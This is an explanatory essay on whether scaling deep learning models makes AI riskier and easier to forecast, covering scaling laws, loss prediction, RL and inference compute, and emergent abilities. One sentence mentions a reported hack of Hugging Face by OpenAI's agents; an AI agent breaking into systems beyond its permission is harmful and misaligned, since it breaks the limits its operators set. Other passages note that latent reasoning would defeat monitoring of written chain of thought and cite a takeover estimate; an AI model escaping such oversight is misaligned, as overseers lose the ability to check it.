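# Does scaling existing deep learning models make AI riskier, and does it make AI progress easier to forecast?

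## What is being scaled, and what the dispute is about

Scaling a deep learning model means giving it more parameters, data or computing power while keeping its design roughly the same. Scaling accounts for much of the progress in language models since 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. AI developers could keep scaling existing models, hold back, or work on a different design. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about which of these is safest and about whether scaling makes AI progress easier to forecast.

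Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* defines it as AI that can match or exceed people on virtually any intellectual task, but usage varies a lot. The same article reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared AGI already achieved, using a definition that one briefly viral billion-dollar app would satisfy. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which could happen slowly or quickly, and smoothly or in a jump.

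### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed a forerunner, the perceptron, which adjusted those strengths with experience. By 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules to this "connectionist" approach, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news outlet Transformer. Deep learning revives the approach with many layers of units. Each connection strength is a parameter, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Nearly all current language models use a 2017 design called the transformer, which can draw directly on earlier pieces of text when it processes each new one.

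During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that really came next. The text is the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

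Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Each token adds −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a body of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a model that always divides its probability equally among four tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4. Developers measure loss on text they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise do well by memorising.

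*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen that much of the later debate goes back to, links prediction to intelligence by describing what a model has to learn as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning which words go together lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, the model has to learn harder things for much smaller gains. A model that always matched "Janelle" with "she" would beat one that guessed the pronoun at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, and errors such as calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later affect the loss even less. People reach about 0.7 bits, and according to Gwern, a model would have to learn causality, common sense and the rest of what we call reasoning to close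 the remaining gap.

So small movements in loss can hide large changes in what a model can do, which will matter a good deal for forecasting.

### Where the computing power goes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Until a few years ago, "scaling" mostly meant doing more of this. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or coding jobs, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good result. They can also use computing power after training, by letting the model write out lengthy reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before it answers.

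OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's latent abilities, and prompting, finetuning and RL as ways to draw them out. Even on that view, the later stages can account for most of the visible progress for years. Earlier GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend, about three thousand times GPT-3's total. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because chips were scarce and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

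OpenAI's published loss figures fit this account. The AI commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same loss despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's gains between them came from RL and reasoning. Pretraining started improving again in 2026. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the comparison somewhat, but the overall pattern agrees with what Transformer reported about compute.

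These stages can overlap. For example, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies RL to next-token prediction and finds that accuracy rises reliably with compute. "Training compute" is also hard to define. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* raises the case of a larger model that generates training data for a smaller one, where it is unclear which model's compute to count.

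### How new is a new design?

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes AI systems as a family tree, which is a better picture than the line people in this debate draw between "existing" models and "new paradigms". Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022 and written reasoning from 2024. How new a system is depends on how far back its most recent common ancestor with today's models is. Forecasting such a system depends on whether trends measured on today's models would still hold for it.

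A larger transformer clearly counts as scaling an existing model. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. The loss kept falling roughly as the fit to smaller models implied, although Gwern had expected the returns to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters. But that fit predicted only loss, and as far as Gwern knew, nobody had made quantitative predictions about which abilities would appear at that size.

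Training that transformer to reason by RL keeps the network's layout but changes the signal it learns from, so the pretraining trend is not much help. OpenAI concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capabilities drastically without lowering perplexity at all. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for separate RL scaling curves. Performance followed an S-shaped curve that flattened towards a ceiling. Some training recipes had lower ceilings than others, while many technical details only changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. With stable recipes, small runs predicted larger ones well. Forecasters can therefore still extrapolate under RL, but they have to fit new curves and know which recipe a developer is using.

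A model that reasons in internal states instead of text is a bigger step. Huginn, the model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly, and more passes at answer time gave better results. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) likewise treats this kind of depth as something to scale separately from the number of tokens written. But the gains from more passes needn't match the gains from more tokens. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on a standard set of school maths problems and found that extra passes helped only marginally and left it far behind models that write out their steps. Huginn has just 3.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about what the design could do at full size, but decent evidence against assuming it will follow the trend for written reasoning. According to *A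 Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), most studies of internal reasoning compare their models with ones that don't reason at all and not with each other, so there isn't much of a separate trend to use instead. Developers also currently watch for trouble partly by reading a model's written reasoning, which they couldn't do with a model that reasons internally.

The possibility furthest from existing models is a brain-like learner, a system built on something close to the brain's learning algorithms. In *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Shapira interviews Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who works on this possibility. The difference in learning speed partly shows how far away it is. Transformer's reporter passed her driving test after about 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions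 of simulated ones. Existing curves show how much slow-learning networks improve with a given amount of data. A system that learned at a human rate would follow a new curve, for which nobody has data yet.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the field's overall pace of progress might carry over to a new paradigm. On this view, labs have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while scaling the old one still produces results. If scaling stops working, they will try existing alternatives on the huge computing clusters they already have, and progress will resume from about where it left off. This could be right, but it requires a suitable alternative to be available when the labs need one, and to make good use of hardware bought for transformers. A continuous pace would also be little evidence of whether the new systems misbehave in the same ways as the old ones, so a change of design may preserve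 the trend that forecasters use while making the existing safety evidence inapplicable.

### From the scaling hypothesis to calls for a slowdown

In 2020, Gwern set out the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design they can apply fairly uniformly, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. Gwern attributed a weak form to DeepMind, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithms for AGI piece by piece, and scale makes each piece stronger.

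Gwern had doubts too. Many algorithms are universal in theory but useless in practice, and pretraining might have needed more text than exists, or absurdly large networks. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* illustrates this worry with a lookup table that stores every text it has seen. Given enough data and memory, the table would also reach any level of predictive accuracy, yet nobody thinks lookup tables are a route to AGI. So it isn't enough to show that performance keeps improving with scale without also showing that it improves far enough with a feasible amount of data and compute. That seems logically correct, but it leaves open whether scaling can do this in practice, and the years since GPT-3 have mostly supported the scalers. In 2022, Gwern reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the curves had not bent and that the big labs had come to accept the hypothesis.

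The success of scaling shifted the dispute to whether AI development should slow down. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some people wanted AI to advance faster because of its benefits. Others shared the institute's fears but thought a pause would backfire by building up an overhang, a stock of unused chips, money and ideas that would permit a sudden jump in capabilities later.

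By 2025 the argument was about whether language models are enough. GPT-4.5 had disappointed, and prominent researchers including Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever said that scaling alone would not be enough. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that would be as big an improvement over transformers as transformers were over their predecessors. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI. But Altman doesn't go that far in the words Marcus quotes, since he could expect a better architecture to exist without expecting the current one to stall.

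The question of speed returned more urgently in 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discuss his request alongside the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In November Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human feedback, gave a series of public lectures. He argued that people should probably slow down now, and put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if they built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

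### Two questions and three courses

Whether scaling makes AI riskier depends on the alternative. One alternative is holding back. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while everyone kept using the current ones. Another is turning to new designs, such as the brain-like learner. A person could consistently think that scaling transformers is more dangerous than waiting but less dangerous than switching to an unfamiliar design.

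Proposals to restrain AI development also differ in what they would limit. A cap on training compute leaves developers free to find more efficient methods. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano proposes pausing algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. Pachocki would set limits using perplexity and other measurements. This would capture gains from better algorithms as well as bigger computers, but he acknowledges that it would miss gains from written reasoning.

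Whether scaling makes AI easier to forecast is a separate question from whether it makes AI riskier, because how predictable a technology is doesn't determine how dangerous it is. In his post, Pachocki comes close to answering yes to both. He expects progress in pretraining to stay informative after other benchmarks stop being useful, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, from roughly 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. He expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse over the same period. But he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, which is a large gap in his forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, made the same complaint about earlier capabilities: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

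The two answers affect each other. If scaling gives people enough warning to prepare, that could offset some of the danger it brings, and this is part of the case for going ahead. Pachocki instead wants developers to use the warning to agree on a limit in advance, and to stay below it until they have better ways to understand and monitor what their models do.

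## How well training loss can be predicted

A limit on perplexity, like the one Pachocki proposes, is easier to stay within if developers can predict a training run's loss before starting it. In pretraining, they can often do this by training a series of small models, fitting a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and extrapolating to the size they want.

### The formula and a worked example

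The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. So doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts B/D^β by about 18%.

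Chinchilla, the model the team trained to test its results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its parameter term is 0.083, its data term is 0.163, and adding the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this run needed about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying both the parameters and the data by ten would raise compute a hundredfold and reduce the two terms to 0.038 and 0.086, for a predicted loss of 1.81.

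A hundred times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.12, or about 6%. Of the original 1.94, 1.69 is irreducible, and the extra compute halves the rest. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1. By the same formula, the next hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.06.

The size of the drop also doesn't show how much a model's abilities have improved. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens and used about as much compute as Chinchilla. The formula puts Gopher's loss at 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks only begins to improve once the loss falls below a certain threshold, so the same small drop could matter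 a lot or hardly at all. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way, so these numbers shouldn't be compared with the 0.7 or so in Pachocki's post.

### The dispute over how to spend compute

Hoffmann and colleagues corrected an earlier law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found that loss fell smoothly with parameters, data and compute over more than six orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's depth and width had little effect. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the amount of data grows as C^0.27. With a hundred times the compute, developers following this fit would use about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data, whereas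 Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both tenfold.

Developers had largely followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 and Gopher differed greatly in size, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, and did better on nearly every test, so developers had been wasting a good deal of compute.

Researchers took longer to work out why the two laws disagreed. Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they should. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), then eliminated the disagreement by correcting three other things: the amount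 of computation counted for the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimizer settings that should vary with model size. They found that carefully reducing the learning rate over the run was not essential.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gets close to Kaplan's exponent using data simulated from Hoffmann's formula. The simulation covers the small models that Kaplan's team used and, like their analysis, leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The explanations for why Kaplan's exponent differs from Hoffmann's don't fully agree, but they all concern choices that distort results most in small models.

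Hoffmann's fit also had a mistake. The team estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The 0.46 came from the formula above, with a reported range of just 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu's team recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula.

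The original team had averaged its errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper made the fit even worse. The re-fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's recommendation, whereas the original constants imply about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the re-fit with a more precise way of reading the chart. Its range is more than forty times as wide as the reported one but is still centred on about 0.50.

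The advice to scale parameters and data equally therefore survived. The forecasts of loss changed more:

| | Published constants | Re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Floor (unlimited parameters and data) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The published and re-fitted constants predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their floors differ by about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the loss. The published constants predict that this increase would bring the loss to 1.81, a level that even unlimited compute would barely reach under the re-fitted constants. The re-fitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, however.

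### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve with a floor, L = aC^b + c. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at any partial results. To keep the test clean, it measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The final loss landed very close to the curve. (OpenAI also forecast some coding scores, which is a harder problem.)

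Ten thousand times is a long way to extrapolate, and a forecast made that early is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But this is one result, which OpenAI chose to publish about its own model. The report shows the match on a chart but doesn't state the size of the error, and outsiders can't reproduce the forecast because OpenAI withheld the model's size, design and training compute.

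Smaller public tests also show good accuracy. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the method to particle physics, using runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to predict the loss of five later models. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits 221 runs of language models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the loss of 24 larger ones with average errors of roughly 1 to 2%, depending on the formula. For a loss of 1.94, a 1% error is about 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.12 reduction from a hundredfold increase in compute.

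In the same test, a formula that predicted loss well was less reliable for deciding how to divide compute between parameters and data. When fitted to the small models alone, it missed the larger models' losses by only about 2%, but its exponent for dividing compute was 0.67, compared with 0.48 when all the models were included. That difference is close to the earlier gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's estimates.

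### What breaks a prediction

Leaving out the floor makes predictions less accurate even over short extrapolations. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* compares formulas with and without a floor on Pythia, a public family of models. At 12 billion parameters, the formula without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, adding a floor cut the formula's average error from 22% to 6% for one set of Pythia models and from 22% to 10% for another.

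Kaplan's law did not include a floor. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave it out find a compute exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, every hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a fifth. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.94, one such increase would bring the loss to 1.54, which is below both estimates of the floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data but knew it had to come eventually. The agreement on an exponent is therefore not very reassuring, because these studies share a formula that must eventually fail.

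*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent also causes larger errors the further a forecast goes beyond the test runs, and that uncertainty about the floor adds to these errors. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results at high compute and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size.

Changing the recipe can be worse, because it may put the large model on a different curve from the small ones. Even a fixed recipe needs tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations, saw an imprecise one with 64, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Larger models were easier to tune, so tuning small models badly could produce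 a misleading curve even if the large run goes well.

Lourie's team also found that different ways of counting parameters make little difference. This seems to conflict with the explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, although that paper's simulations include models thousands of times smaller, where the vocabulary takes up most of the parameters.

A forecast of loss can survive a change in the test text. Kaplan's team trained models on one collection of web text and tested them on others. Loss on the other texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in parallel with loss on the training text. Changing the training text is riskier for a forecast, because it can alter how much the model learns from each token. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data shifted the best balance towards more parameters and fewer tokens.

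Developers may also run out of text. Hoffmann's team never trained a model on the same data more than once, so their formula describes training on new tokens. They projected that the best use of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion tokens. Developers with less text than that would have to repeat it, paraphrase it or generate more, and the formula would no longer apply.

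*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a replacement law for training on repeated and paraphrased text. The paper fits the law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, then uses it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger, with up to 64 passes through the same text. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, but the typical error was about 8%. On a loss of 1.94, that would be around 0.15, which is more than the gain from a hundred times the compute in the worked example. The law may well help developers decide how often to repeat their data, but it is much less accurate than forecasts for training on plentiful fresh text.

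### Whether a new architecture changes the slope

Suppose the loss above the floor falls as k/C^α, where C is compute and k is a constant. An improvement that only lowers k shifts the curve. It acts like a fixed multiplier on compute, so if it matches the effect of doubling compute in a small run, it does the same in a huge one. An improvement that raises α changes the slope, and its benefit grows with scale. A forecaster can adjust the old curve for a shift but needs new measurements to estimate a new slope.

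In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether past improvements had changed how steeply loss falls as compute increases. They took a modern transformer and reversed several refinements made since 2017, such as a better way of encoding word positions. The slope stayed almost the same. Most refinements individually helped less than doubling the compute would, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains.

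The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text in sequence and carries a running memory, grew with scale. Gundlach's team found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 2017 levels of compute gives a gap of about 77 times, and extending them to 2023 levels gives a gap of several hundred times. Kaplan's team had earlier found a likely reason, which is that their LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where there was more preceding text to use.

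Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the arrival of the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's. If they're right, forecasters can expect the next refinement to behave much like earlier ones, but they can't expect this of a new architecture, which might do worse than the transformer in small experiments and overtake it later.

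The evidence is fairly thin, though. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on the kind of long extrapolation that tends to go wrong. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Small changes aren't always simple shifts, either. Lourie and colleagues found that moving a normalization step earlier in each layer helps more as models grow. A difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers seems likely, but its exact size at the scale of current models is unknown.

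### Reinforcement learning and inference

RL needs a different formula, because developers usually measure the share of problems a model solves, and this can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses the following curve (with some letters changed here to avoid confusion with the pretraining law):

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

R is the share of problems solved after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and M is the ceiling. H is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s is the steepness. If s is about 2, as in one of the study's fits, the model has made 80% of its eventual gain at twice H and 94% at four times H.

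In the largest test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. This forecast was much easier than OpenAI's for GPT-4, because it covered a doubling of compute rather than a ten-thousandfold increase, and it extended the run of a single model rather than predicting a large model from small ones. The researchers left a law that covers both model size and RL compute to future work.

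The ceiling also depends on easily overlooked details. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, which is larger than the difference of about 0.02 between repeated runs of the same recipe. Small batches of problems gave better results early in training but worse results later, so developers who choose the recipe that is ahead after a short run could pick the wrong one.

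It isn't clear that developers can predict where performance will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the curve usually flattens only at amounts of compute that most training runs never reach. Below those amounts, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Both formulas forecast maths performance reliably up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning, where training is noisier. Even if the two formulas agree over the measured range, they can disagree badly beyond it, because one levels off and the other keeps rising past 100%, which is impossible.

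RL may also take a lot of compute to improve a model. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord compared it with inference, the compute a model uses when it answers, using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1. On a maths competition test, a hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. On a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many factors of ten, so RL would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Charts for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, showed a roughly similar result, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

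Ord explains that RL had nevertheless been a bargain because developers started with almost none. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger adds only 9% of the pretraining cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive overall. Inference doesn't have this problem, but developers have to pay for it every time somebody uses the model.

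The ratio of 10,000 to 100 is a useful rule of thumb. It comes mainly from charts by one company, OpenAI, which left out the compute figures, and from a type of test where scores have to level off. The straight-line fits in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* support Ord's assumption about the shape of the curve over a limited range, but they don't test his ratio. The effects of RL and inference are also hard to separate because, as Ord argues, much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning.

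The gains from RL also depend on the pretrained model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute, and it had a higher fitted performance ceiling. A forecaster who extended the smaller model's curve would have underestimated how well the larger one could perform after RL.

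## How well abilities can be predicted from scale

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model's loss falls predictably as developers scale it up, and its average performance across many tasks tends to improve too, but nobody can tell in advance when it will acquire a particular ability. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than any single day. Performance on one task can change quickly while the loss hardly moves, because that task makes up a tiny part of the text on which developers measure loss.

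Three-digit addition is the clearest example of an ability that seems to improve suddenly with scale. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the full model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that wrote programs, the share that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. These jumps may be less sudden than they look. For instance, GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell how steeply its addition improved between those sizes.

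Ganguli and colleagues also describe a second kind of surprise, which arises because language models accept any text as input and so may have abilities that nobody has thought to test. They prompted Anthropic's models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, though they think no language model should be used for this. The larger models came close to the accuracy of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, and showed similar racial bias. An ability like this could improve smoothly with scale and still surprise people because nobody was measuring it.

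### The dispute over emergent abilities

Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of apparent jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above chance. That scale varied between model families. Arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10²² FLOP in GPT-3 and at about 10²³ FLOP in Google's LaMDA. They also noted that better training data could make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

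When test scores don't improve as models grow, people can easily misread the reason. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, given a single example in the prompt, did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the one-directional design but used about five times Chinchilla's compute, and it beat chance. Scaling was enough, although nobody had predicted how much the task would need.

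In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute the jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
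|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 raises the score only from 0.001 to 0.11, while the smaller increase from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it from 0.11 to 0.60. So a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.001 chance of answering each question correctly would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and would seem unable to do the task at all.

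Schaeffer's team tested this explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using models from the GPT-3 family. As the models grew, accuracy on whole answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. A larger set of questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model's top choice is correct and none otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team also produced new jumps in image models by choosing a harsh metric.

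This is good evidence that a harsh metric can create a jump, but it doesn't show that every jump has this cause. The arithmetic curves rest on only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The 92% figure would also be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. The formula is only approximate because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, a model's errors aren't independent.

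Wei's team had considered this explanation a year earlier and found some support for it. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling at model sizes where scores were still flat. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning suddenly become better than random.

Later researchers found jumps that remain under gentler metrics. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a loss threshold that remained when the researchers scored models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, by the probability they gave to the correct choice and by the Brier score. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's results, so whether a gentler metric removes a jump seems to depend on the models and the task.

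*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. On sums longer than those in training, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure (the loss on the model's worst token). If large models behave the same way, the average over many runs could rise smoothly with scale even though each run either gains the ability or doesn't. Developers can rarely afford to train their largest model more than once, so the average wouldn't help them much in predicting whether that model will gain the ability.

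*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. That looks right, and it means people have no general way to predict which abilities will improve smoothly.

### Why smooth progress can still surprise people

Even where a sudden jump in performance is due to an all-or-nothing metric, that metric is often the one people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. In such cases the abrupt curve accurately describes how useful the model is, even if its underlying ability improves gradually.

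In principle, a forecaster could predict the smooth quantity and convert it into a score, but the conversion magnifies errors. In the ten-token example, a forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.90 per token will predict a score of 0.35. If the accuracy turns out to be 0.95, the score will be 0.60. On a task with a hundred steps, expecting 0.99 per step when the actual accuracy is 0.995 produces a forecast of 0.37 instead of 0.61, so an error of half a percentage point per step becomes an error of 24 points on the task. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty in practice. The loss on their six tasks improved smoothly, but they couldn't use it to predict where the scores would start to rise sharply.

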